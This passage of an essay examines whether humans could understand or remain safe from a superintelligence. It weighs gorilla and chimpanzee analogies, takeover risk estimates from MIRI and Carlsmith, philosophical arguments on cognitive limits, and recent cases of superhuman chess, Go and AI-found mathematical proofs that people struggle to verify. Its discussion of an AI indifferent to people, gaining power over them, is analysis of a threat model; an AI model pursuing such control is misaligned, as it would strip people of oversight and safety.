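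Limited attention may explain why most people seldom think about chimpanzees, but a farmer who cuts down a forest he knows they live in does it because he wants the land. Paying more attention to the chimpanzees would not give him another field. A superintelligence might have so much that it could spare people while giving up very little, and the case of the mountain gorillas suggests that this would help, but it would still have to care about people at least a little.

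The author also hopes that a machine that understood the world very accurately would come to value its beauty and balance. A commenter replied with a standard thought experiment, in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips could understand the world perfectly and find its beauty in a well-made paperclip. The objection seems right, because people can evidently understand an animal without being kind to it. Much of what they know about chimpanzees has come from laboratories that kept them in cages.

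Even if a superintelligence did not care about people, their usefulness might protect them for a time. Economists have long known that someone who is better at everything can still gain by trading with someone who is worse, and some optimists expect a superintelligence to keep people around for this reason. MIRI replies that people did not keep trading with horses once they had cars. People turned many horses into glue, and the survival of the rest depended on how fond people were of them.

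The comparison with chimpanzees can't establish how much a superintelligence would care about people. Human feelings about chimpanzees are a product of human evolution and culture, and as a commenter on the post said, there is little reason to expect a machine's psychology to resemble ours. Chimpanzees also had no influence over what people would care about, whereas AI developers are trying to influence what AI will care about. The human record does show that greater intelligence is compatible with both Goodall's attitude toward chimpanzees and the farmer's.

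### What the gorilla can establish

In *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (2026), Mike Brock, who writes the newsletter *Notes from the Circus*, objects to the way podcast guests use gorillas to argue about superintelligence. He says the comparison gives listeners a picture of helplessness without showing which capacities would make people helpless. In his account, guests move from a machine that is better at some task to one that is smarter in general, then to one that pursues a future of its own choosing. He argues that each step needs its own evidence, and that using the word "smarter" obscures these steps. He wants to know what the machine could do and how that would turn into power over people who might resist.

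This complaint is fair about the podcasts and about the short remarks Brock quotes from a 2015 radio interview with Bostrom. It is less fair to Carlsmith and Ngo, who do say which capacities matter and how they might lead to control. Once a writer has explained this, the comparison with gorillas adds little to the argument, and the strength of Carlsmith's six premises doesn't depend on it.

Carlsmith still finds the comparison useful. Carlsmith (2024), in *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, cuts it down to one premise, that advanced AIs would be like a second species more powerful than people, and one conclusion: "That's scary." He admits that this is very far from airtight, but it is often what he says when he has only two sentences to explain the risk. MIRI is warier, at least officially. It lists overreliance on analogies among the common mistakes people make about AI, because a machine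 with human-like intelligence would be unlike both the machines and the animals that people are used to. (The crabgrass and the horses appear in the same document.)

At least one species has gained so much power over its close relatives that their survival depends on its choices, without being stronger than they were or wishing them harm. The analogy shows that such a relationship is possible, so anyone who thinks nothing similar could happen to people needs to explain what would prevent it. Several things might, including the limits of what intelligence can do without experiments and the fact that people design the machines. Someone who thinks it will happen has just as much to explain, because most pairs of species have no such relationship.

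The analogy can't be used to estimate how likely that outcome is. Such an estimate would require a good number of past cases that resembled the new one in the ways that matter. There is only one past case, and it differs in ways that probably matter a lot. Ngo thinks people should still take the argument seriously, and borrows an example from Russell. If a message from space announced that aliens would land within a century, people might doubt that it was genuine, or that the aliens were hostile, but they would be foolish not to prepare.

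How much to worry depends on questions that evidence about gorillas can't answer, such as whether AI systems will have large goals of their own and whether people will be able to correct their mistakes. Estimates of the risk vary widely, even though everyone has the same evidence about gorillas. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%. MIRI's leaders put the chance of human extinction at over 90% unless governments step in aggressively and soon.

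## Whether some things are beyond human understanding in principle

As far as anyone knows, no amount of teaching would get a chimpanzee to understand why two towns needed a road between them. The claim that people would be equally unable to understand a superintelligence relies on the premise that no mind can understand most of what a far superior mind does. Philosophers were arguing about a related question, whether there are truths that humans could never understand, long before anyone applied it to AI.

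People who call something incomprehensible may be making any of three claims.

| Claim | Example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| No person could ever understand it | Perhaps how brains produce consciousness, but every example is disputed | One person understanding it, at any time |
| No person could understand it in the time available | A plan that takes ten years to follow and goes into effect tomorrow | A quicker way to follow it, or a delay |
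| No person understands it now | A proof that nobody has read yet | Somebody reading it |

The fact that nobody understands something now doesn't prove that nobody ever could, though people often cite it as evidence. But understanding something too late can be as bad as being unable to understand it. Scientists were capable of understanding why South Asia's vultures were dying, but they took about a decade to find the drug responsible, and by then most of the vultures were dead.

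### Rats and prime numbers

The best-known argument for permanent limits comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who uses the example of a rat in a prime-number maze. To solve it, the rat must turn right at the second, third, fifth, seventh and eleventh branches, and so on through the primes (blog post, *Cognitive Capacity*). Rats can learn very complicated mazes, but Chomsky says that no amount of training gets them through this one, because "they simply lack the relevant concept" (*Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, 2014).

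Chomsky cites no experiment, and a short maze would be a poor test, since a rat might memorise the turns left, right, right, left, right. A longer maze would be a better test. After 97 branches, a person who had worked out the rule would know to turn right at the 101st and the 103rd, while a rat that had somehow memorised all 97 turns would have to guess.

Chomsky explains the limits of human understanding through biology. The genes that let people grow arms and legs also prevent them from growing wings. Similarly, he expects that whatever makes some concepts easy for the mind to form puts others out of reach. He therefore divides questions into problems, which people have the mental equipment to solve, and mysteries, which they don't. The division depends on the species. Ants and bees navigate by instinct in ways that people can match only with instruments. He suggests that a differently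 built intelligence might find our mysteries simple and wonder why we couldn't see the answers.

The philosopher Colin McGinn named this kind of limit cognitive closure in a 1989 paper on consciousness. A mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory that its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp. A monkey is presumably closed to the theory of electrons. McGinn argued that people are closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. In *McGinn's Ultimate Mystery (Mysterianism)*, Kuhn quotes him calling the bond between mind and brain "a mystery that human intelligence will never unravel".

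In *Too Hard for Our Kind of Mind*, published in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Jerry Fodor summarises McGinn's view: we are either not smart enough for the problem or "smart in the wrong way". Fodor adds that these may be the same thing. The difference could matter for AI, because if people are smart in the wrong way, a machine might understand things they can't without being more intelligent overall.

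Thomas Nagel argues in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) that a person could know every physical fact about a bat's brain and sonar and still not know what being a bat is like for the bat. He may well be right, but this limit has nothing to do with superior intelligence, and it applies to knowing the bat's experiences rather than its activities. Biologists can detect a bat's hunting, tell it from other behaviour and predict it, and they know how the sonar works and what it is for. They reach all five grades of understanding without knowing what being a bat is like. People might likewise be unable to imagine a superintelligence's inner life, if it had one, but able to understand what it was doing.

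### From other species to ours

The argument behind the rat example is roughly that every other species has limits to what it can understand, and people are a species too, so people have limits. Chomsky calls this a truism for anyone who accepts that humans are part of the organic world.

Some things must be beyond human understanding in one sense, because a brain has a finite number of cells and nobody can hold a million digits in mind. It is less clear whether there are truths that people could never grasp, since that depends on why other species have their limits. If rats, monkeys and goldfish all fail because they lack something that people have, such as language, their failures are poor evidence about people. Similarly, someone who had only seen boxes labelled with single letters, which run out after 26, might wrongly conclude that all labelling systems run out. Ordinary numerals never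 do, because they reuse ten digits in different positions.

Chomsky makes the good reply that something infinite can still have limits. There are infinitely many whole numbers, but the square root of two isn't one of them, and English has infinitely many sentences, but none of them are in Greek. So a mind could produce new ideas forever and still never reach some truths. His examples are a little unfortunate, though, because mathematicians extended the whole numbers to include the square root of two, and English speakers can learn Greek. He could answer that both were always within human reach.

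Nobody can prove that some truths are beyond human understanding by giving an example, because someone would have to grasp a theory to confirm both that it is true and that no person can grasp it. People can see that rats don't understand prime numbers because people understand them. We should therefore expect to have no confirmed human example, whether or not such truths exist.

### People as universal explainers

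The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, thinks nothing is beyond human understanding in principle. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he rejects the worry that people might one day be to machines as insects are to people. He argues that all thinking is computation, and that any computer with a certain basic set of operations can imitate any other. He concludes that a human brain can think anything a machine can, given enough speed and memory, and that technology can supply both.

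Deutsch calls such creatures "universal explainers", according to Fourmilab's summary of his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. When Horgan asked him about consciousness in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, he replied that "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery", but that reply alone would not persuade McGinn.

Deutsch does explain why he thinks animals are different. In Nautilus' *Are We Important to the Universe*, he says that evolution can give a living thing knowledge only of what affected whether its genes spread, so it can't provide knowledge of quasars. People, he says, guess at explanations and criticise their guesses, and an explanation can be about anything. He also claims that no other ape can imitate a complex behaviour that is new to it, because this requires knowing what each part of the behaviour is for. The orangutans that hung up hammocks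 at Camp Leakey suggest that the difference between people and other apes is less sharp than he claims, but it could still be real.

The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar distinction in a passage that Vinding quotes. Hanson was answering the suggestion that future machines would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. He says that goldfish do not understand us mainly because they seem unable to understand anything abstractly. He argues that a mind that can think abstractly and knows a good deal about minds in general should be able to understand the general nature of much more capable minds.

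The writer Ramez Naam, whom Vinding also quotes, tests this idea on an extreme case, a computer built around a star to use all its energy. Naam says he could calculate how much computing it could do in the star's lifetime. He could also predict that several such machines would have to wait for each other's messages, because nothing travels faster than light. Between neighbouring stars a little over four light-years apart, for example, a question and its answer would take more than eight years. And he could use game theory and evolutionary theory to work out something about how patterns of information inside the machine would compete for its resources.

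No chimpanzee knows anything comparable about people, so the goldfish comparison is wrong as it stands. But most of what Naam describes is knowledge of what the machine could not do, or of what any machine in its position would tend to do. Someone who reads a bank's electricity meter can work out the most computing its machines could be doing without knowing whether they are paying wages or laundering money. Similarly, people might understand the physics and economics of a superintelligence fairly well and still have no idea why it was digging a particular hole. Hanson claims only that we could understand the "general nature" of such a mind, which seems plausible.

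Vinding adds that the step from no symbolic language to advanced symbolic language can happen only once. People went from no physics to predicting the motion of the planets very accurately, and a machine could improve those predictions only slightly. He argues that biology can't have another advance as large as the one from no understanding of evolution to today's understanding. Early humans presumably had much the same potential to learn these things, but they had no culture that could teach them.

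Even if Vinding is right about this step, there could be steps of a different kind. Before language existed, no animal could have foreseen what it would make possible, and people may be no better able to foresee the next such change.

Chomsky sees the physics behind Vinding's planetary predictions as evidence of human limits. Newton's theory predicted the planets' motion by assuming that bodies attract each other across empty space, an idea Newton thought absurd. According to Chomsky, scientists responded by lowering their aims from understanding the world to understanding theories about it.

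This history doesn't clearly favour either side. In 1915 Einstein replaced Newton's attraction with curved space and time, in which the effects of gravity travel no faster than light. His theory removed the part that Newton found absurd, although the philosopher David Hume had thought such secrets would stay obscure forever. But few people would say curved time is easier to picture than a pull across empty space, so Chomsky could fairly reply that physicists had exchanged one mystery for another.

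### Carrying out the steps

Deutsch's strongest argument comes from computer science. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that a single simple machine, given the right instructions, could carry out any computation that any other machine of its kind could. Nielsen's *Interesting problems* describes a broader principle, named partly after Deutsch, that a universal computer can simulate every physical process. Most physicists would probably accept something like this principle, though it is not a theorem.

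If a superintelligence is a computer, a person following Turing's rules with a pencil could take every step it takes, given enough paper and time. But a modern chip can do a trillion steps in a second, which would take a person about 32,000 years at one step a second without sleeping. Deutsch accepts that people lack the speed and memory, and expects technology to make up the difference.

Speed would not be enough, because carrying out a computation isn't the same as understanding it. A commenter in the forum discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* says that with endless time and paper he could probably compute an enormous number, but that doing so would have little to do with understanding it. To understand it, he would have to fit it into a picture of the world and be able to reason with it. Deutsch likes Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was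 alone. Another commenter replies that the pencil helped Einstein because the important points ended up back in his head.

Some universal machines need only a couple of dozen rules, each specifying what to write and where to move next when a certain mark appears. A patient trainer could perhaps teach pigeons to follow these rules by pecking. With enough paper and enough generations of pigeons, the birds could then carry out any computation, including one that modelled a quasar, but nobody would say they understood quasars. So the universality of computation can't be what separates people from other animals. To make that distinction, Deutsch needs his separate claim that people can create explanations of anything, which no theorem proves.

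He could answer that people will eventually add hardware to their brains, making the extra memory part of the person who understands. This may happen, but the commenter who wrote about Einstein's pencil points out that his augmented future self might still be unable to explain things to his present self, just as he couldn't have explained semiconductor physics to himself in kindergarten. Fourmilab's summary even includes "our own intellectually transcendent descendents" among the tools people might use to explain everything. If understanding a superintelligence requires such descendants, that understanding will be of little help to people alive when the machine is built.

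People often understand long computations without following every step, because they find a shortcut. Adding up the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 at one per second takes more than eleven days. But the first and last numbers add up to 1,000,001, as do the second and second-last, and so on for 500,000 pairs. Someone who notices this can get the answer in a minute and also knows why it is right. How much of a superintelligence's reasoning people could understand therefore depends a good deal on whether such shortcuts exist.

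### Proofs that AI must be incomprehensible

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* that for some decisions of an advanced AI, no explanation can be both 100% accurate and comprehensible. He gives the example of a system that approves or refuses mortgages by weighing a hundred facts about the applicant. An explanation that includes only the two most important facts is inaccurate, because the other 98 also affected the decision. A complete list of facts and weights is accurate but is of no use to the applicant.

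Yampolskiy generalizes the argument by comparing explaining a decision to compressing a computer file without losing any information. Some files can't be compressed. There are 1,024 strings of ten zeros and ones but only 1,023 shorter strings, including the empty one, so no method can give every ten-digit string a shorter code of its own. He concludes that some decisions have no complete explanation simpler than the whole system that made them.

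The mathematics is correct, but Yampolskiy's standard for understanding is too strict. A rejected mortgage applicant may only want to know that the system would have approved her if she had earned £2,000 more. That explanation can be entirely accurate even though it mentions only one of the hundred facts. By Yampolskiy's standard, nobody understands why a government put a road through one valley instead of another, because a complete account would have to include every memo and the mood of every official.

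A successful AI succeeds largely by finding patterns, and strings that can't be compressed have none. This is a reason to expect many of the AI's decisions to have fairly short explanations, but it doesn't guarantee it. A good decision could depend on a hundred thousand slight regularities, none of which matters much alone. Yampolskiy would then be right in practice, and the accurate short explanation would be that many small factors added up.

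Yampolskiy also appeals to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Under this theorem, if a set of axioms is consistent, rich enough for arithmetic, and listable by a computer, then some true statements about numbers can't be proved from it. He argues that if decisions correspond to such statements and explanations to proofs, some decisions have no explanation. He admits that this correspondence might not preserve what the decisions are about. A larger problem is that a program that has reached a decision did so in a finite number of steps, and a list of those steps proves that it reaches that decision. Gödel's theorem might prevent anyone from proving that the decision was the best one, but that limit would apply to the machine as much as to people.

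A third argument starts from the fact that simple machines can't do everything that more complex ones can. A machine with a small fixed memory, for example, can check whether the brackets in a formula match only up to a certain depth. Yampolskiy thinks people would be similarly limited compared with a machine that could hold a trillion items in working memory instead of about seven. But he grants that people belong to the same class of machine "theoretically, given infinite time", and a person with paper can count brackets as deep as the paper allows. His argument therefore supports the claim that people could not follow a superintelligence in the time available, but not that they never could.

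### Counting distinctions

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) asks whether large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. Part of the case is a counting argument, which is easiest to follow with a tiny model.

Suppose the inside of the model consists of ten switches, each on or off. It has 2^10, or 1,024, possible states. Pierucci and colleagues define a property as any set of states. For example, "the third switch is on" picks out 512 of them, and "exactly one switch is on" picks out ten. Each state is either in a given set or not, so there are 2^1024, or about 1.8 × 10^308, possible properties.

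There are far fewer short descriptions than properties. An alphabet of 30 characters allows fewer than 10^148 strings of up to 100 characters, including gibberish, so descriptions of that length can describe at most one property in 10^160.

In this small case, people could still describe any property by writing yes or no for each of the 1,024 states, which would take about a page. With 100 switches, the list would have more than 10^30 entries, and nobody could write it. If the switches could take any value on a continuous scale, as in the idealised model that Pierucci and colleagues use, there would be more properties than finite descriptions.

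But we can't tell from the number of possible properties which ones a model uses. A thermostat with a ten-bit temperature sensor also has 1,024 readings and 2^1024 possible properties, and the only one it uses may be "below 19 degrees". Counting the possible properties of brain cells in the same way would suggest that the brains of people and rats contain a vast number of distinctions that can't be described.

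If a model uses a distinction, its connections pick out the relevant states, so a complete list of those connections is a finite description of the distinction. The list might contain billions of numbers and help nobody understand it. Even then, a description would exist, though it would be too long for people to take in.

Pierucci and colleagues accept that counting the possible distinctions can't show whether a trained model uses any that fall outside human concepts, because most are arbitrary and play no part in what the model computes. They say only experiments can show this. They add that existing research may make models look more familiar than they are, because researchers usually start with a human concept, such as truth or refusal, and look for it inside the model.

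They propose starting from the model instead. Researchers would look for a recurring internal structure, change it, and check that the model's behaviour changes in a consistent way. If every attempt to say what the structure represented then failed, it would be a candidate for something beyond human understanding. A hypothetical example is a structure that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes a program's result. "Broken expectation" roughly describes what these have in common, but the structure might represent something more exact.

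Such a discovery would show that nobody had the right concept yet, but people might still be able to acquire it, because they learn many concepts from examples. A child can recognise dogs long before she can say what a dog is. Similarly, researchers who had seen enough cases that activated the structure might begin to recognise new ones before they had a word for them.

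## What people understand of machines that outperform them

Machines now outperform the best people at chess, Go and a good deal of mathematics. None of them is a superintelligence, but they are better evidence for or against the incomprehension claim than the comparison with chimpanzees and skyscrapers, because the weaker party is human. Chess players have already learned some of a machine's concepts from examples, without needing words for them.

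### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became far better at chess than any person by playing against itself. It did not learn from human games, so it could have found ideas that chess players had missed. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such ideas and tried to teach them to people.

AlphaZero turns each position into a long list of numbers, which it uses to guide a search through possible continuations. The researchers looked for candidate concepts, each a set of weights on these numbers that scored continuations the program preferred above ones it rejected. They chose the weights with the smallest total, which usually gives most of the numbers a weight of zero. For example, if the only numbers were 4, 2 and 7 for a preferred continuation and 4, 5 and 3 for a rejected one, the third number would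 get all the weight because it separates the two best.

Some candidate concepts might be impossible to teach, so the researchers tried to teach each one to another program through examples, and kept it only if this improved the program's moves. Grandmasters might already know others, so each concept also had to contain something found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.

The researchers turned the remaining concepts into puzzles for four of the world's best grandmasters. In one position, most players would capture with a rook and keep playing on the king's side of the board. AlphaZero instead moved its queen to the back row to start regrouping its pieces on the other side. The grandmasters tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried more. All four did better on the later puzzles, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans.

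Four players is a small sample, and some of the improvement could have come from getting used to the puzzles. The selection of concepts is a bigger limitation. Schut and colleagues had discarded every concept that another program couldn't learn from examples, so their result is weak evidence of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. It does show that people can understand some of the knowledge that a superhuman player has and they lack. The claim that people can't understand a superior mind is about most of what that mind does, so this experiment doesn't refute it, but does make it less obvious.

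### Go after AlphaGo

In 2016 an earlier DeepMind program, AlphaGo, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators. Within a few years, professionals could practise at home with programs stronger than any person.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) uses one of these programs to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The program compared a player's chance of winning after the actual move with the chance after moves the program might have made. If the chances were 47% and 50%, the player's move was three percentage points worse. Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also played more moves that nobody had played before, and these became associated with better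 decisions.

A player could improve in this way by memorising the openings the machine plays most often, much as Lloyd Morgan's terrier may have memorised where to put his head to open the gate. A change in the setup would again help to tell memory from understanding. In Go, this happens when the opponent plays an unexpected move, and a player who had only memorised a sequence would have to work out a reply without it. Averages over many thousands of games can't easily separate memory from understanding, and both probably contributed to the improvement.

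People have also understood things about Go that the programs missed. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a top program by slowly surrounding a large group of its stones while playing elsewhere on the board. Most human players would have seen the danger. Another program had found this weakness, but Pelrine learned the method and used it without a computer's help.

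### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The mathematician Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that mathematics may have had its own version of AlphaGo's move 37 in November 2026. On the 20th, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude.

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are up to any given number. Up to a trillion there are about 37.6 billion, and the estimate is too high by 38,263. The hypothesis implies that the error at that point is less than about 1.1 million, and it sets a similar limit for every larger number.

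Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, but no paper explaining the argument. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes him as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and notes that no human has read all the code. In *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Landymore (2026) reports that there is also a written version of some 60,000 pages, but that Alpöge withheld it, saying he couldn't produce anything readable.

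Three months earlier, Terence Tao, one of the most respected mathematicians alive, had warned in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that an important theorem might soon have a proof that had passed every check but that nobody could explain, and this soon happened.

### What a proof checker does

In formal proof checking, a computer verifies that every step of a proof follows from the rules. Suppose a proof contains the lines "No even number greater than two is prime" and "58 is an even number greater than two." A later line may then be "58 is not prime." The checker doesn't need to understand what a prime number is to find the two earlier lines and confirm that a rule allows the step.

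A patient clerk could check a shorter proof the same way, but this one is too long. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that a checker called nanoda accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the main theorems depend. A clerk who checked one a minute, eight hours every working day, would need about 12 years. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records a run of the same checker that took under 28 minutes.

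A proof can pass a checker and still mislead people, because it may prove something other than what they think. The volunteers behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, therefore carried out four checks before certifying the proof on 21 November, as the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains:

1. *The statement is right.* Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows how this can go wrong with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. If a programmer forgets to exclude zero, the statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis.
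2. *The code compiles.* Dozens of people ran it on their own machines and got the same result.
3. *The code proves that statement.* Two independent tools compared the theorem at the end of Alpöge's code with Mathlib's version and found that they were the same.
4. *The proof is valid.* Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, went through every step. They worked on an exported copy that could not run any malicious code hidden in the original.

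The last check uses several programs because any one of them might have a bug, as Lean itself did earlier in 2026. Two of the programs come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, provided ordinary set theory is sound.

Rubinstein and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude's help, but Claude only operated the checkers and did not judge its own work. The results came from ordinary programs that anyone can rerun, and many people have.

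All this makes the proof more certain than most human proofs. De Toffoli and Duede point out in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians often leave gaps and small mistakes in their proofs, and rely on readers to fill in what everybody in the field knows.

### Knowing that it is true and knowing why

A chessboard with two opposite corners cut off has 62 squares, but 31 dominoes, each lying on two neighbouring squares, cannot cover them. A computer could prove this by trying every arrangement and producing a record of the search for a checker to confirm, but nobody would learn from that proof why the dominoes don't fit.

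You can tell without a search that dominoes can't cover a chessboard missing two opposite corners. Every domino covers one white square and one black one. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the damaged board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and at least two squares are always left over. Someone who has noticed this also knows that the dominoes won't fit if you remove any other two squares of the same colour. The record of the computer's search doesn't show that, so the computer would have to search again.

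This is the difference between the third and fourth grades of understanding, applied to mathematics. A person who trusts the Lean files can predict that no counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis will turn up. To know how the proof works, they would have to be able to say what would happen if some part of it were different. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who has done much to promote Lean, said a few days after the announcement that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett).

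De Toffoli and Duede go further and argue that a proof has to be something people can share and learn from, so an argument nobody understands doesn't count as one. This seems wrong as a definition of "proof", since the same 17 million lines could then become a proof later, when somebody finally understood them. But they are right that mathematicians wanted a proof they could learn from. Few mathematicians seriously doubted that the Riemann hypothesis was true, and the hope was that a proof would explain why.

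### Two weeks of reading

A much shorter proof soon followed. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original's length. It passed Rubinstein's checks the next day. Sernau's group also wrote a 300,000-line version meant to be easier to read. Most of the original proof's length evidently had little to do with its ideas.

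The outline is also becoming clear. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide by Bartosz Naskręcki, divides the argument into 14 parts and summarises it in a few sentences. The hypothesis is about where the zeta function equals zero. The proof puts an upper bound on a sum over prime numbers, and a zero in the wrong place would eventually make the sum exceed that bound. Mathematicians understand this last part well. The hard part is establishing the bound, which takes chains of constructions called theta lifts. For numbers of size x, a chain has about √x links, or about a million for numbers around a trillion.

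Rubinstein has started a guide in the style of an ordinary paper, using Claude and two other AI systems. The first version appeared the day after the announcement, and a second version of 265 pages followed a day later. The guide is far from finished, because it reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other statements and doesn't fully prove any of them. But those statements are in terms number theorists already use.

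Nine days after Alpöge's announcement, *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (Axiom Math, 2026) extended the method to prove a similar result for many other number systems. The paper describes the core of the method in one sentence, which is to work out upper and lower limits for a single quantity, notice that the largest terms agree, and use what remains to control a sum over primes. But Axiom develops AI for mathematics, so this may be better evidence of what machines can do with the proof than of what people can.

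Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist there, talk about the proof.

People understand the plan and some of the parts, but nobody seems to have followed the whole argument yet. It is long and combines many specialities, and readers have had only two weeks to study it. Theta lifts and most of the other tools that Naskręcki's guide mentions were part of number theory long before Claude existed. The proof is an example of something that no person understands now, but nothing about it yet suggests a concept that people could never form.

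### When the answer is short

The machine's answer is sometimes short enough to check by hand. The Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had worked on since 1939, is about maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Some of these maps never send two nearby points to the same place. The conjecture was, roughly, that such a map never sends two distant points to the same place either.

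Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, presents a map in three dimensions, found with the AI model Fable, for which this is false. It sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same place. Part of this is easy to check. If the inputs are x, y and z, the third output is

2x − 3x²y − x³z

For the first point, every term is 0. For the second, this is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0, and for the third it is −2 − 4.5 + 6.5 = 0. Checking the other two outputs takes a few more lines. One also has to check that the map keeps nearby points apart, by calculating a quantity called the Jacobian and finding that it is always −2.

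Anyone who does these sums will know that the conjecture is false, but not where the map came from. Tao says that it looks like "a massive miracle". The Jacobian of a map this complicated can have up to 1,329 terms that vary from place to place, and here they all cancel out. Each of the three formulas has at most 120 coefficients to adjust, so nobody would expect to find such a map by trial and error.

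Other mathematicians soon explained the map geometrically. Tao then rewrote the explanation to rely on less specialised knowledge and fewer coincidences, though he admits that some remarkable ones remain. He did this partly as an exercise for himself, but it may also be useful. The conjecture was still open in two dimensions when he wrote, and someone who knows why the three-dimensional map works has a better chance of telling whether something similar could work in two.

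Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song did something similar with an algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, which is the cheapest way to connect a set of points, such as towns that need a cable network. For decades computer scientists had wanted a method without random choices whose running time grew only in proportion to the size of the network. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the three as saying that AI "entirely generated" the main ideas of their solution. They then verified, simplified and clarified the argument for other people.

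Khanna and his colleagues took an idea that they had not found themselves, made sure that it worked, removed what it didn't need, and explained the rest to others. No animal is known to have done anything like this with a human activity. Sydney's cockatoos can copy each other's way of opening a bin, and sperm whales may have taught each other to avoid whalers, but they pass on only what to do.

People can do this partly because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. It takes a while to work out by hand which two numbers multiply to give 8,051, but anyone told that they are 83 and 97 can confirm it in a minute. So if a machine finds something that people can't, that is only weak evidence that they couldn't understand it. In mathematics, finding and understanding are clearly different abilities, though Urban's staircase treats them as one.

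### More than anyone can read

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. The next day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Shtetl-Optimized* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. One of them settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain puzzles. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for much of her career. She texted him that the paper read like the work of someone "on psychedelics" and was impossible to read without help from an AI. When she asked an AI for two particular claims, it assembled them from pieces scattered throughout the paper.

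Many of the papers are less certain than the Riemann proof and harder to read than they should be. About 45% came with some Lean code, according to Xena. In about 38 of 290 cases, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said it did. A sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three of the papers that had no code.

If a careful reading of one paper takes an expert two months, reading the whole release would take about 120 years of expert time. A hundred suitable experts could finish it in 14 or 15 months if they did nothing else and no new results came out. But on one day in November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s about the limits of computation, and the spanning-tree algorithm also appeared. The next day, Aaronson could already describe the general plan of the VP ≠ VNP proofs, though he stressed how little of them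 he understood. If results keep arriving faster than people can read them, the backlog will grow no matter how clever the readers are.

Tao calls this "proof indigestion". He divides the work on a problem into finding a proof, verifying it, writing it up clearly, getting other mathematicians to absorb it, and giving it its proper place in the textbooks. Machines have greatly sped up the first two stages. He expects them to get better at writing, but doubts that they can do much about the last stage, which depends on many people slowly agreeing on the right way to see a result. Good writing can even make a proof harder to absorb. When a human author struggles with a step, the text usually shows it, so readers can see where to slow down, but an AI may make the hard steps and the routine ones look equally easy.

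Mathematicians already relied on proofs that hardly anyone had read. The original classification of finite simple groups, a sort of periodic table of symmetry, fills many thousands of pages, and most people who use it have studied very few of them. But each page had an author who understood it. A collection of correct results that nobody has understood would be new, and people could use it only as the New Jersey hawk used the crossing signal, by relying on one thing to follow another without knowing why.

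### Fields with nothing to check against

People can check a stronger machine's work unusually easily in chess, Go and mathematics. A bad plan in chess tends to lose, usually within a few hours, and a proof checker rejects a bad proof. People also know what the machine is supposed to be doing, which they may not in other fields, though what it is actually aiming at is a separate problem. Even in mathematics, checking depends on people agreeing about what the question means. For the recent machine-checked classification of finite simple groups, the statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena reports not having met anybody who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

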